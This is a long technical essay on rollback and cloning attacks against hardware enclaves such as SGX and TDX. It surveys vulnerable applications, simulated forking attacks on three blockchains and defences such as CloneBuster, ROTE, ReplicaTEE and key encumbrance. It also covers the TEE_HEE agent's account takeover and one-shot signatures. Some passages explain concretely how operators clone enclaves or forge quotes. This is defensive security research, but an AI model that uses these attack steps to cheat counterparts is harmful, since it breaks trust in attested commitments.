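To find out how many SGX applications had this weakness, Briongos and colleagues started from two curated lists of SGX papers and projects. They excluded libraries, frameworks, attacks and projects without documentation, which left 72 applications. Working from the paper that introduced each application, they asked whether an operator could gain anything by restoring an old state or running clones. They didn't count attacks that only shut a service down.

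They found that 14 of the 72 were vulnerable to cloning. Seven of these save no state, so they have nothing to roll back, but an operator can still divide their users between instances. Another four save state without protecting it against rollback or cloning. The remaining three, NeXUS, ShieldStore and BI-SGX, use a monotonic counter, which protects them against rollback but not cloning.

The survey lists 15 applications that rely on a counter alone to prevent rollback. It marks cloning as not applicable to ten of them, and a counter was enough for those ten because a second instance gives the operator nothing to exploit. Clones defeat three of the others, and the remaining two use a trusted third party against clones. The booking agent is more vulnerable than the ten because its second instance can make another promise.

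Briongos and colleagues found that nine of the 14 databases they examined were vulnerable to cloning. In one of these, Aria, two clients can share a set of customer records. If the operator connects them to different instances, each client can update the same record and see only its own version. Two applications outside the database group, X-Search and PrivaTube, mix requests from many users to hide who made each one. An operator who gives every user a separate instance can match each request to a person.

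The one-in-five figure applies to published designs on two lists, and systems in commercial use may do better or worse. It is based mostly on reading documents, because 58% of the proposals had no complete open-source implementation. The figure also dates from 2023, since Briongos and colleagues present their 2026 paper as an extension of 2023 work that reached the same totals. The survey therefore can't show whether developers have since become more careful.

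### Three blockchains

Of the 72 applications, 11 use a trusted third party to prevent forking, and nine of those use a decentralised ledger such as a blockchain, which is a public record whose order many computers have agreed on. If an enclave has to record each new state on the ledger, or rebuild its state from the complete record, the operator will find it hard to maintain two histories, though this protects only the data that goes through the ledger.

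*When Trust Becomes a Vulnerability*, a report from CASA, a security research cluster in Bochum, describes a study in which researchers simulated forking attacks on Ten, Phala and Secret Network, three blockchains that use enclaves. Each blockchain has a different weakness, and each weakness has a counterpart in the booking example.

In Ten, the enclaves hold a lottery to decide who proposes the next batch of transactions. Each draws a random number, and the lowest wins. An operator gains nothing by restoring an old state, because a contract on the Ethereum blockchain rejects any batch that builds on an out-of-date block. Running clones does help, because each clone gets its own draw and the operator can submit only the lowest. If ten operators run one enclave each, each operator has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them runs ten clones instead, that operator has ten of the 19 draws and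 wins about 53% of the time, even though every clone runs the draw correctly. A booking company whose agent promised to settle disputes by a random draw could likewise run several copies and submit only the draw it preferred.

Phala runs smart contracts, programs whose state the blockchain records, inside enclaves. Users can query a contract for free, and a single enclave answers each query. An operator can clone that enclave and cut the clone off from the network before a transaction arrives, so the clone keeps the old state and gives users out-of-date answers. Phala's enclaves send regular signals to show they are active, but at the time of the study no enclave checked whether it was still receiving signals from the others. The researchers suggested adding this check and including the latest block number in each answer so that users could see how old the answer was.

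If the booking agent recorded its promises on such a ledger, the weather service could still get a wrong answer by asking an isolated clone whether the block was free. To avoid this, the service would have to read the ledger itself, or at least check the ledger block number in the clone's answer against the ledger's current block number.

The problem in Secret Network involves two instances of a contract, not two enclaves. A user's query contained an encrypted hash of the contract's code, but the contract's address was not encrypted. An operator could therefore redirect the query to another contract with the same code but a different state. The hash would match, and the user would get an answer from the wrong instance. The proposed repair cryptographically binds the address to the query, so the enclave can check that the query was meant for that contract.

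The researchers reported all three weaknesses to the projects in July 2024. Phala replied in its *Clarification on Worker Node Cloning Attacks* (2025) that the problem affected only its older type of contract, under unusual conditions, and that no user data had leaked. It also said it was improving query verification. According to CASA, one of the three projects has finished its fix and the other two are still working on theirs.

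Even so, the 2026 survey lists Phala as protected against both rollback and cloning by a trusted third party. Three of the survey's four authors worked on the blockchain study, so they knew about the attack. They most likely carried the entry over from Briongos and colleagues, who had listed Phala the same way in 2023, before the researchers reported the weakness. Neither version of the survey discusses the conflict. The entry also makes some sense as a judgement on Phala's transactions, which go through the ledger, because the attack exploits the free queries that bypass it.

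### Defences on a single machine

One way to stop clones is to use up a resource they need. Proof of Luck, another blockchain design in the survey, reserves every monotonic counter on the machine when it starts, so a second instance cannot get one and cannot run. This requires no outside party, but it prevents every other application on the machine from using a counter. Briongos and colleagues report that hardware counters are unavailable to SGX programs in the cloud, so this method cannot be used there.

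Briongos and colleagues built CloneBuster to detect clones without a counter or a third party. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the machine share. An instance fills a particular part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly times how long reading it takes. A running clone fills the same part of the cache, pushing out the first instance's data and slowing its reads. Other protected programs use different parts of the cache. The developer decides what the program does after an alarm, and the obvious choice is to halt.

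With the longest observation period and its developers' preferred setting, CloneBuster achieved an F1 score of 0.999 on an otherwise idle machine and 0.994 beside a video encoder that used the memory heavily. The F1 score combines missed clones and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Against the attack on BI-SGX, CloneBuster missed 0.04% of clones and raised a false alarm 0.15% of the time. It slowed a set of cryptographic programs by about 5%.

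The attacker in these tests controls the machine's operating system and can trigger false alarms by filling the cache with other data, which stops the program but doesn't hide a clone. Briongos and colleagues are less sure about an attacker who keeps interrupting the instances at chosen moments, and their prototype doesn't yet handle one who slows down its timer. They also trust the cloud provider to report the processor type correctly, because lying would damage its reputation.

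The studio needs protection from the program's owner, whereas CloneBuster is designed to protect the owner from the machine. In the deployment that Briongos and colleagues describe, the owner may tell each instance which part of the cache to watch. A dishonest owner could have two instances watch different parts, and they would never detect each other. The studio should therefore accept CloneBuster only if the measured code fixes which part is watched.

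Many newer services run on confidential virtual machines (Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP), which protect a whole operating system and its programs instead of one enclave. Phala (2025) announced in September that it was abandoning SGX for TDX and a similar NVIDIA product, after a research team extracted SGX signing keys from servers with an older type of memory and used them to forge quotes.

This change doesn't solve the problem of restored states. Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine a hardware counter that keeps its value after a shutdown. TDX has registers that record what the machine loads while running, but they reset at the next launch. An operator who restores an old disk therefore restores the program's old record of its promises, unless something outside the virtual machine stores the newer state.

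Cloud providers often supply a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in most personal computers. The TPM standard includes monotonic counters, and the booking agent could use one. The counter is only as reliable as the storage behind it, because restoring an old copy of the virtual TPM also restores the old count. The studio might accept the counter if a large cloud provider ran the virtual TPM and the booking company couldn't alter its storage, but it shouldn't accept one from a company that runs its own servers.

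### Defences across several machines

ROTE stores each program's counter in a group of enclaves on different hosts, so an operator who controls one host can't turn the counter back. Nimble does something similar for cloud services. A group of small enclaves stores a fingerprint of each program's latest state, and a majority must confirm that a state is current. If the booking agent had to get this confirmation before each promise, two clones starting from the same state could not both get it.

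The group itself can be cloned during setup. An operator who started two copies of the whole group could let each confirm a different history. Briongos and colleagues describe how ROTE avoids this with a trusted administrator, who gives the group's secret keys to no more than one enclave on each machine. A related system, Narrator, replaces the administrator with a blockchain. Each new member derives an identifier from its sealing key and checks the blockchain for it. Clones on one machine have the same sealing key and therefore the same identifier, so the second one finds it there and does not join.

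The choice of administrator matters to the studio. If the booking company sets up the group, the studio has to trust the company not to set up a second one.

Soriente and colleagues designed ReplicaTEE for owners who want to run several instances of a program but limit how many. A management service, also running in enclaves, holds the program's secret keys. When the cloud starts a new instance, the service checks its quote and, if the program is below its limit, records the instance and gives it the keys. The service can't detect when the cloud has stopped an instance, so each instance receives a lease and must shut down if the lease isn't renewed before it expires.

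The records are on a separate group of storage servers, which can tolerate one compromised server out of three or two out of five. In tests, starting an instance took about 270 milliseconds, of which attestation took 260 and updating the records took 10. Renewing a lease took less than a millisecond. Limiting the number of instances therefore adds little delay, but requires someone to run the extra servers.

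ReplicaTEE limits only those instances that need secret keys. Soriente and colleagues say that a cloud provider can start any number of enclaves that don't need them. The program's owner also supplies the keys and may set the limit. That is reasonable when the danger is malware in the cloud, but the booking company could register its agent twice, as separate applications with a limit of one each. The studio would need to know that the agent's key existed in only one place, and a limit on the number of instances doesn't establish that.

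A different approach, taken by the hardware designs A2M and TrInc, is to let the operator run clones but prevent them from making contradictory statements. A2M is a protected log in which a program can add entries but can't change or remove them, and the device signs each entry together with its position. TrInc simplifies this to a counter and a signing key. The device signs each message together with a counter value and never uses that value for another message.

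This suits the single promise well. The published rule could state that only the statement numbered 1 is a valid promise of the block. The device will sign only one such statement, however many instances request it. If the studio has number 1, the weather service can get number 2 at best, and knows that it is invalid. Neither customer needs to know about the other. But both must insist on the same device, because an operator with two devices can get a statement numbered 1 from each.

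A ledger can record which device or instance is currently valid. The agent creates a new key pair each time it starts, and the ledger lists the public key of the one valid instance. Customers accept only promises whose signatures match that key. A clone has a different key, and the company can't register that key without visibly replacing the first one.

The ledger must record a fingerprint of the agent's latest state as well as the key. Otherwise, the company could stop the agent, restore it from a file saved before it made its promise, and register the restarted instance, which would have a valid new key but no record of the promise. A new instance must therefore show that it has loaded the latest state before it can take over.

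Every promise then has to wait for the ledger. On public blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, the most recent entries can still change, so a careful customer waits longer. The customer also has to read the ledger from a source that the booking company doesn't control, or the company could show the customer an old copy.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost | Whom the counterpart must trust |
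|---|---|---|---|
| Counter checked at restart | Old states on one machine | Needs a counter, which SGX in the cloud lacks | Whoever makes or runs the counter |
| Reserving every counter (Proof of Luck) | Clones on one machine | Other programs can't use counters | Hardware maker |
| Watching the cache (CloneBuster) | Simultaneous clones on one machine | About 5% slower; occasional false alarms | Hardware maker and cloud provider |
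| Limiting instances (ReplicaTEE) | Extra instances that need the program's keys | Management service and at least three storage servers | Most of the storage servers, and the program's owner |
| Replicated counters (ROTE, Nimble) | Old states and conflicting updates by programs that use the service | Several machines and a delay for each update | Most of the group, and whoever set it up |
| Signed logs and counters (A2M, TrInc) | Contradictory statements from one device | Special hardware | Device maker |
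| Ledger of the current instance | Promises from unregistered instances and old states | Waiting for the ledger | The computers that maintain the ledger |

All of these entries assume that nobody has extracted the hardware's signing keys.

For the single promise, the ledger is the strongest of the seven because it also covers clones on other machines. A clone elsewhere can't open the original's sealed file, but it can start with a blank one, and its quote will show the same measurement. Watching the cache or reserving the counters on the first machine doesn't prevent this. If the studio and the weather service both consult the ledger, they will reject the clone wherever it runs.

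The second booking agent from the shared cluster runs different code from the attested agent, on a different machine, and makes no promises to anyone. It doesn't need the attested agent's file or counter and never appears in the register, but it can still book the rest of the cluster with the company's password. A principal with this kind of override would pass CloneBuster's check every time, so a pass doesn't make the counterpart any surer that the principal is bound. To stop the second agent, the cluster itself would have to refuse any booking that didn't come from the registered instance.

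## Giving one instance sole control of a key or account

If the cluster accepts bookings only from one registered instance, none of the company's other agents can book a machine, no matter how many it runs. The counterpart then needs evidence only about that instance and one account, and doesn't have to look for copies.

The cluster still has to recognise the registered instance among all the programs that might send it a request. It can do this with a key that only that instance holds, but not with a measurement, because clones share the same measurement. In a digital signature scheme, a private key produces signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. *Key-bound identity* means treating whoever can sign with a particular private key as the party that made the commitment.

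### From a quote to a key

The booking company could set this up in five steps:

1. Its agent starts in an enclave and generates a key pair there. The published code never releases the private key.
2. The agent requests a quote and includes a hash of the public key in it.
3. The counterpart checks the quote as before. It now also knows that the private key originated in an enclave running this code.
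4. The cluster registers the public key for the company's account and disables the password and every other way of booking.
5. From then on, the cluster accepts a booking only with a signature from that key. Each booking has a serial number, so nobody can submit the same one twice.

The company can still start its second agent with different code. That agent can generate its own key and sign a booking, but the signature won't match the registered key. The cluster needs no record of the agreement between the two companies. It only has to check signatures, because the program that holds the registered key books at most half the machines.

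The enclave has to generate the private key itself. If an employee generated it and loaded it afterwards, the company could have kept a copy, and the quote would not show whether it had. The counterpart therefore has to read the code that creates the key as carefully as the code that limits the bookings.

It also matters who checks the signatures. The film studio that wanted a promise of spare machines could check them itself and ignore any promise without the right signature. The counterpart in the cluster can't screen the company's bookings this way, because they go to the cluster. If the cluster still accepts the password, insisting on signed messages doesn't help the counterpart.

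### When the principal offers another key

Suppose that on Friday afternoon the company sends the cluster a second public key with a valid quote. The first machine may have failed and lost its private key, or it may still be working and the company may want two agents that each book half the cluster. The quote is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the cluster's rule for accepting keys.

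| Rule for a new key | What a dishonest company can do | What an honest company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any key with a valid quote for the program | Book half the cluster through each of two instances | Nothing |
| Accept any key that the company's staff register | Register a key that an employee holds | Nothing |
| Accept a new key only if the old key signs a handover | Nothing, if the program passes on its records and then stops signing | Losing access if the machine fails before the handover |
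| Accept no new key until the agreement ends | Nothing | Losing access if the machine fails at any time |

The first two rules are convenient, but under either one the key adds almost nothing to what the quote alone provides. The last two make the key a real constraint, but they also hurt an honest company whenever a machine breaks.

In the cluster, that drawback is tolerable. Suppose a company's machine fails with probability *q*, leaving the company with 0. The company expects 3(1 − *q*) from an agreement with a fixed key and 1 without an agreement, so it should agree as long as *q* is below 2/3. If the same key also controls something worth 100, which the company would lose along with the key, it should agree only if *q* is below about 2%.

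Web browsers face the same difficulty. A browser accepts any key for a domain once a recognised authority has certified it, and the domain's owner can get any number of certificates. Sun, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *TEE-enabled Social Games* how they handled this difficulty at a livestreamed magic show for Bobu, a character whose fans vote on what he does. Volunteers let a program post one tweet from each of their Twitter accounts, but the permission they had to grant covered far more than one tweet. The organisers wanted to prove that they couldn't misuse that permission.

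The program generated the private key for the show's website inside an enclave. Public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, so an auditor could list every certificate for the show's domain and check that each one had a matching quote. A certificate with no quote would have pointed to a key held outside the enclave. The enclave also generated a key for the Arbitrum blockchain, where a smart contract recognised it as the show's authorised key. The contract served as the monotonic counter that stopped the program from using a volunteer's permission twice.

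The contract can reject a substitute key immediately, but the logs only reveal one after it exists, perhaps after visitors have relied on it. A counterpart in a one-shot game needs the immediate rejection. Sun and colleagues also acknowledged that each volunteer still owned the account and could withdraw permission at any time, and that whoever owned the show's developer account at Twitter could have cut off the program's access. They considered this "partial encumbrance" good enough for a magic show and suggested full control of the account for higher stakes.

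### TEE_HEE

Taking sole control of an ordinary web account takes a lot of work, because websites give users many ways in. A user can reset a password by email or phone, stay logged in on several devices and authorise other apps. In October 2024, people from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport and Flashbots, two projects that work on blockchains and enclaves, tried to close all of these routes on one Twitter account so that only an AI agent called TEE_HEE could control it.

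Nous Research was reacting to AI accounts whose independence nobody could check. For example, a person had to copy @truth_terminal's output and post it by hand, so followers had to trust that he hadn't edited it. According to Nous Research, a developer's promise to forget the password would not have helped, because people can't forget on purpose.

The team ran the agent on Intel TDX, in a virtual machine with no administrator login. They gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that this account had none, then changed the password to one it generated inside the enclave.

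Next, the program opened Twitter in an automated browser, logged in and changed that password too. It linked the Twitter account to the email address it had just taken over, then deleted any phone number, disconnected all apps and closed all sessions. If it had not taken over the email account, the team could have regained access by requesting a password reset. They could also have regained access through any session it left open.

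The program then obtained an access token, which let it post every 30 minutes without operating a browser. It also generated a private key for an Ethereum wallet. This was much simpler because Ethereum has no password reset and whoever has the private key controls the money.

Right after changing the password, the program requested an attestation quote that included the Twitter account's name. The published code could produce such a quote only after taking over the account. Besides verifying the quote in the usual way, a follower only had to check the account name.

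The arrangement was set to end seven days after launch, when the program would print the credentials to a log so that the team could recover the account or give it to another agent. Anyone who read the code could know this in advance, and a promise by TEE_HEE about the eighth day would have been no more reliable than the team's own word. The team could also unplug the machine at any time, which would have stopped the posts but wouldn't have let the team write any.

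The language model ran outside the enclave, as it did with Jin and colleagues' chatbot. The program sent its queries to OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to models from many companies, and the team said it trusted OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. If somebody there had altered the answers, TEE_HEE would have posted the altered text, even though its password would have remained safe. A booking agent built this way would have a serious flaw unless the code inside the enclave also checked the model's answer against the limit of half the cluster.

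Twitter also kept its power over the account. A developer wrote in *Seers X AI agent* that X, as Twitter is now called, had taken down *Seers*, another agent that used enclaves, for breaking a rule, and that the team wasn't sure which one. The platform could also have returned TEE_HEE's account to its former owners if they had complained of a theft. The quote would have remained valid, because it showed only who had the password when the program requested the quote. The TEE_HEE team suggested that platforms could run part of their login systems in enclaves, which would make an agent's control of an account easier to prove.

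Later projects have filled some of these gaps. *TEE.CEO* describes an agent with two halves. One ran on TDX alongside TEE_HEE, and the other ran a 70-billion-parameter model in an enclave on an NVIDIA graphics processor. In principle, this protects the model in the same way as the password. But the developers describe the model as a mixture that includes Gemini and OpenAI, so some queries may still have gone to outside companies. In commercial systems, the bigger changes in 2025 and 2026 have been in how enclaves get their keys and who is allowed to run the hardware.

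### Encumbered keys

TEE_HEE's wallet is an example of *key encumbrance*, which means holding a key inside an enclave so that even its nominal owner can use it only as a program allows. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform built to show how much this could disrupt cryptocurrency systems, which assume that one person or organisation controls each private key. An enclave generates the key and applies rules about who may use it and for what. An account's owner could rent out its vote while keeping control of its money, and nothing on the blockchain would show that two people were using the same address.

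Each asset in the wallet has one controller at a time, but a controller whose turn is about to end could have the enclave sign a transfer, keep it private and publish it after the next controller takes over. Ethereum numbers every transaction from an account and accepts each number only once, so the enclave can prevent this by waiting for a transaction with the signed transfer's number to appear on the blockchain before it hands over control.

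The company might also have used a booking key before the agreement, under a program with no limit, and have a signed booking for the whole cluster ready to submit. The counterpart should insist on a key that the approved program generated itself, or have the cluster cancel all earlier signatures.

The counterpart in the cluster wants encumbrance, but encumbrance can ruin other systems. In an online election, a voter with an encumbered key could sell her vote and give the buyer proof that she can't change it. An ordinary proof of knowledge doesn't reveal that the key is encumbered. It shows that somebody can compute with the secret, and D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak (2026) point out in *SPoCK* that an enclave can do that without letting anyone see the secret.

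As a countermeasure, Austgen and colleagues propose a *proof of complete knowledge*, which shows that somebody has the whole key unencrypted and can use it without restriction. One way to produce this proof is for the owner to give the key to a public program running in another enclave. The program shows the unencrypted key to the machine's operator and attests that it has done so. An enclave with a strict policy would never release its key to such a program.

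Another method uses no enclave and requires the prover to compute an enormous number of hashes. It relies on the assumption that only a fraction of them can pass through an enclave or a group of machines that share the key, so the prover must have the other inputs in the clear, which are enough to work out the key. This takes a lot of computation even for an honest prover, and researchers earlier suggested using outdated Bitcoin-mining hardware. D'Antona and colleagues require the prover to compute the hashes one after another. A group that shares the key must exchange messages at every step, which slows it down, and the prover therefore needs to compute far fewer hashes. Their design might run on standard hardware, and a memory-intensive variant protects better against enclaves.

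If the booking company can give the counterpart in the cluster a proof of complete knowledge for its booking key, the company has that key in the clear and therefore has an override. If it doesn't provide a proof, the counterpart learns nothing, because anyone can decline to provide one. The counterpart still has to rely on the quote and the code to establish that the key is encumbered.

### One key for every approved instance

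When a key exists in only one enclave, a power cut can destroy it. TEE_HEE's team could accept that risk for a week, but a business that uses the key to protect customers' money or data can't. Many services therefore get their keys from a separate key service, which also runs in enclaves.

Like ReplicaTEE's management service, the service checks each new instance's quote before handing over a key, but it doesn't limit the number of instances. If the measurement is on the list of programs approved for that application, the service derives the application's key from a master secret and the application's identifier, then sends it over an encrypted connection. The derived key is always the same, so a replacement instance on another machine can open the old records.

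*Dstack* (2025) presents the framework that TEE_HEE ran on, which includes a key service of this kind. Phala's engineers did much of the work on the framework, and the company's documentation lists secret management among dstack's main features. A developer can have an attested application running in minutes with an ordinary software container and a configuration file.

With this convenience, a signature shows only that some approved instance signed the message, so the key belongs to the program and no longer to one instance. The booking company's second agent still can't get the key, because it runs different code and its measurement isn't on the list, but a clone gets the same key as the original. If two clones of the spare-machines agent promise the block, one to the studio and the other to the weather service, both promises will have valid signatures from the same key.

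A program that enforces a limit on a total therefore also needs a shared record, or a service that gives the key to only one instance at a time. The counterpart also needs to know who can add programs to the approved list, because that person can give the key to a program with different rules.

A counterpart can usually tell the two arrangements apart by reading the code. If the program generates its key at random and never exports it, only that instance has the key. If the program requests the key from a service at startup, the counterpart must also read the service's code and check its quote to learn who else can get the key.

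### Exclusive control without an enclave

The TEE_HEE team claimed that exclusive ownership of an account is possible only with enclaves, and they ruled out three cryptographic alternatives. They were right about two. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, but the person who makes the proof knows that secret. Sun and colleagues note that someone who held the Twitter credentials to prove things about them could also steal them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data it can't read, but somebody must be able to decrypt the result, so the problem of who holds the key remains.

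The third, multiparty computation, can do more than the claim implies. Several parties each generate a share of a private key, and they sign messages jointly without putting the shares together. If every party checks each message against the agreed rule before contributing, they sign only what the rule permits. Austgen and colleagues accept that this could encumber a key in principle, although less practically than an enclave. Users must trust the parties not to collude.

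How serious that drawback is depends on who holds the shares of the key. If the booking company runs all the holders, it can reassemble the key whenever it wants. If the counterpart has a share that every signature needs, the company can't book any machine without the counterpart, and the counterpart doesn't need to trust any hardware. But the counterpart could then refuse to sign bookings the company is entitled to make.

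Independent parties would avoid this. Suppose three of them hold one share each, and each has a 10% chance of selling its share and is out of service 10% of the time, all independently. If a signature needs all three shares, the company has a 0.1% chance of being able to buy the whole key, but its honest agent can't book 27% of the time. If any two shares are enough, both figures are 2.8%. The counterpart couldn't distinguish a sold key from a safe one, because the signatures would look the same.

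The team didn't mention quantum computers, which might provide a kind of exclusive control that ordinary computers can't. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In 2020, Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry used this fact to propose *one-shot signatures*, in which the private key is a quantum state and signing a message destroys it. Their security proof had a critical flaw. Shmueli and Zhandry repaired it in 2025 and gave the first concrete construction.

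Huang and Vaikuntanathan simplified that construction in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025). First, someone everyone trusts publishes a few scrambled programs that sort a huge number of bit strings into hidden sets, each with a label. The signer's quantum computer then prepares a superposition, a state that combines many strings at once, and measures only the label, which is the public key. The remaining state combines all the strings in that set and is the private key.

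In a toy version, the set might be 001, 010, 101 and 110. To sign the message "0", the signer steers the state towards strings that begin with 0 and measures it, which gives either 001 or 010. To sign "1", she steers it towards strings that begin with 1 and gets 101 or 110. Anyone with an ordinary computer can check that the string belongs to the labelled set and starts with the right bit. After the measurement, she has one string and no superposition, so to sign a different message she would have to find another string in the same set. She could guess one from a set of four, but the real sets are so large and well hidden that finding another string is infeasible if the scheme's assumptions hold.

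One-shot signatures would suit the agent that may promise its block of machines only once. If the studio and the weather service both knew the public key for the block, the company could sign a promise to only one of them. Restoring an old file, starting a clone or breaking into an enclave wouldn't let it sign a second. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, note that ordinary computers would need a ledger or a trusted bulletin board to do the same.

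But anyone can generate a new pair of keys, so the company could give the studio one public key and the weather service another. Both customers have to agree in advance which key counts for the block, and they may still need a bulletin board for that. A one-shot signature also doesn't show that a program chose the message, because whoever has the quantum state can use it to sign any one message.

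One-shot signatures refute part of the TEE_HEE team's claim. A person who hands over a password may have kept a copy, and the new owner can't find out. Muraleedharan and colleagues explain that one-shot signatures lead directly to "quantum lightning", quantum states that even their maker can't duplicate. Someone who receives such a state and tests it knows that nobody else has it, without trusting a chip manufacturer. This gives exclusive ownership to a person with a quantum computer, but not yet to a program that its owner can't overrule.

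It is also far from practical use. The size of the private key depends on a security parameter λ, typically 128. Ignoring constant factors, Shmueli and Zhandry's scheme needs λ⁴ qubits, or about 268 million, and Huang and Vaikuntanathan reduce this to λ², or about 16,000. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) reduces it to a multiple of λ, with a security proof that treats the published programs as perfect black boxes. The signer has to keep these qubits intact from when she creates the key until she signs.

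The scrambling is an even greater obstacle. It requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can learn how it works by reading it. Muraleedharan and colleagues designed complete circuits for the signatures but left out the obfuscation because every known method still requires too much computation. Without it, their scheme isn't secure. In their simplified version, anyone who knew the public key could recreate the private one unless the obfuscation also covered the first step of key generation.

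### Who has the machine

For now, a counterpart that wants exclusive control will usually have to rely on an enclave, whose security depends partly on who has physical access to the server. In 2025, researchers with that access forged SGX quotes. Four weeks after their attack became public, a similar one produced forged TDX quotes that passed verification. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as outside the protection they offer, and software updates can't remove the weakness.

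This is a bigger problem for commitments than for ordinary cloud computing. A hospital that rents a protected machine can take some comfort that the cloud company has little to gain from attacking it. The booking company, however, could benefit from obtaining its agent's key, and it may keep the server on its own premises.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that a quote therefore needs to come with a verifiable statement of who has custody of the machine and whether it is safe from tampering. Ordinary TDX quotes contain no such statement. Google publishes the startup software for its protected machines, and the essay points out that someone could run it at home and get a quote that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

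Amazon and Microsoft already provide something close to a statement of custody. Amazon signs the quotes for its Nitro enclaves, so a valid quote also shows that the machine belongs to Amazon. But Nitro doesn't encrypt the machine's memory or protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. Microsoft's protected machines have a certificate identifying them as part of its cloud, but customers can't confirm that the Microsoft software underneath matches the published source code.

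Intel has proposed a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement. Every processor already puts an identifier in its quotes. Under the proposal, the data centre's operator would sign a statement that it controls the processor with that identifier. After a suspected break-in, the operator could reset the processor, which would give it a new identifier and make the old statement useless. Any hosting company could take part, so customers wouldn't depend on the three largest clouds. By the first half of 2026, Intel had published the specification but not the tools to use it.

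An alliance of blockchain projects is developing Proof of Cloud for operators that can't or won't sign such statements. At present, human witnesses verify that a particular provider controls a particular machine, but their visits provide little evidence of what happens to the machine afterward. The alliance also plans to link the processor cryptographically to a security chip in the same machine, and later to add continuous monitoring. Neither was in operation when the essay appeared, and outsiders couldn't yet search the register of verified machines.

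According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either had other controls on who could run a machine or introduced them afterwards. For instance, Secret Network automatically admits machines in Microsoft's cloud but requires a whitelist entry or a vote for machines elsewhere.

The essay also notes that adding operators makes a wrong result easier to catch but a secret easier to leak. If ten operators run the same calculation, a single honest one can reveal an error, but any of the ten can leak a secret they all hold. A key that a service gives to every approved instance carries this risk of leaking. If each of ten machines has an independent 1% chance of leaking the key, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

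A statement of custody is useful to the counterpart only if the company that signs it is independent of the principal. A large cloud provider would risk its business by helping one customer to cheat another, although a government could still compel it to open a machine and keep that secret. If the booking company ran its own data centre, it could sign a truthful endorsement for the server that holds its agent's key, but the endorsement would only confirm that the booking company itself controls the server.

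## Upgrades, shutdowns and how long a commitment lasts

Suppose the booking company keeps its server in an independent data centre, and the cluster accepts bookings only from the attested agent's key. The company may still be able to install a new version of the agent or switch it off. Companies often do both, usually for good reasons, but either can break an agreement, depending on when it happens and what the agent promised.

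### A quote on Monday and a move on Friday

Say the two companies take turns. On Monday (time 0), the principal's agent sends its quote. On Wednesday (time 1), the counterpart keeps to half the cluster while the principal finishes a large job. On Friday (time 2), the principal's agent is supposed to keep to half in return. The payoffs are the same as before, so if the principal books the whole cluster on Friday, it gets 5 and the counterpart gets 0.

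The principal gains nothing by replacing the agent on Tuesday if the counterpart asks for a new quote on Wednesday morning. The counterpart sees an unfamiliar measurement and doesn't give up its capacity, and both companies get 1. A principal that wants to cheat therefore waits until Thursday. If the counterpart asks for another quote on Friday, it will discover the replacement, but it gave up its capacity on Wednesday and can't get it back, so it gets 0 whether or not it checks.

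Exclusivity therefore has to last from time 1 until the principal's move at time 2 is final, here the end of Friday's peak hours. Before Wednesday, the company can rewrite its agent every day without harming anyone. From Wednesday to Friday, neither the agent nor the cluster's rule about who can book may change in a way that releases the principal from the commitment.

Repeated checks are more useful when the counterpart can perform in instalments. Suppose the companies split the deal into ten exchanges, each with a tenth of the payoffs, and the counterpart asks for a quote before each one. A principal that switches programs in the fourth exchange gets 0.5 instead of 0.3 that time, but the counterpart notices before the fifth and stops cooperating. The principal does better by waiting until the tenth to switch, which leaves the counterpart with 2.7 in total instead of 0.

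But if the counterpart is certain that the principal will cheat in the tenth exchange, it won't cooperate in the tenth. The ninth then becomes the last exchange in which the principal has anything to gain, so the same reasoning rules out cooperation there and in every earlier exchange. Instalments limit the loss for a counterpart that already thinks the principal is reasonably likely to be bound, but they don't give it a reason to think so.

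### Fresh quotes

Engineers call a quote fresh if it still reflects the current state of the machine. In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a general design for attestation called *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. It describes three ways to establish freshness.

The machine can sign the time along with its other claims, but this requires a reliable clock, and many enclaves can only read an untrusted clock outside the enclave. The second method is to include in the quote the random number that the counterpart sent when it first checked the booking agent. Some of the facts in the quote may still be older than the number, because a machine might record something at startup and sign it hours later.

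In the third method, a central service regularly sends everyone a new identifier, and each quote includes the latest one. The cluster could send one every minute, so its customers wouldn't need to exchange random numbers with one another. But an attacker who delays these messages can make an old quote look current, and the IETF's document warns that the usual protections against dropped or reordered messages don't prevent this.

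Whoever relies on the result also decides how old it can be. If the counterpart accepts results up to ten minutes old, it can act at 6:00 on a result from 5:55, even though the principal could have replaced its agent at 5:56. The IETF acknowledges that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, and aims only to make this gap acceptably short.

The gap can also be much longer than ten minutes. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert*, a draft from May 2026, covers machines that send attestation evidence when they request a certificate. The certificate authority can use a random number to check that the evidence is fresh, but other people may rely on the certificate for months afterwards.

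In the IETF's design, the party that relies on an attestation typically controls a resource, gives access to machines that pass, and can shut out a machine that fails a later check. The cluster can do this to the booking company on Friday, but the counterpart can't because it controls nothing the company still needs.

### Attesting each action

The cluster can ask for a quote with every booking. Jin and colleagues' chatbot already does something similar. Each of its answers comes with a new quote that covers the program's measurement, the user's message and the response.

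For a booking, the hash would cover the request and its serial number. If the principal replaced its agent on Thursday, the new program's quote would show the wrong measurement, and the cluster would reject the booking before it took effect, leaving the counterpart with no loss to recover. If the cluster ignored the quotes and the company forwarded them to the counterpart, the counterpart would again learn of the breach too late.

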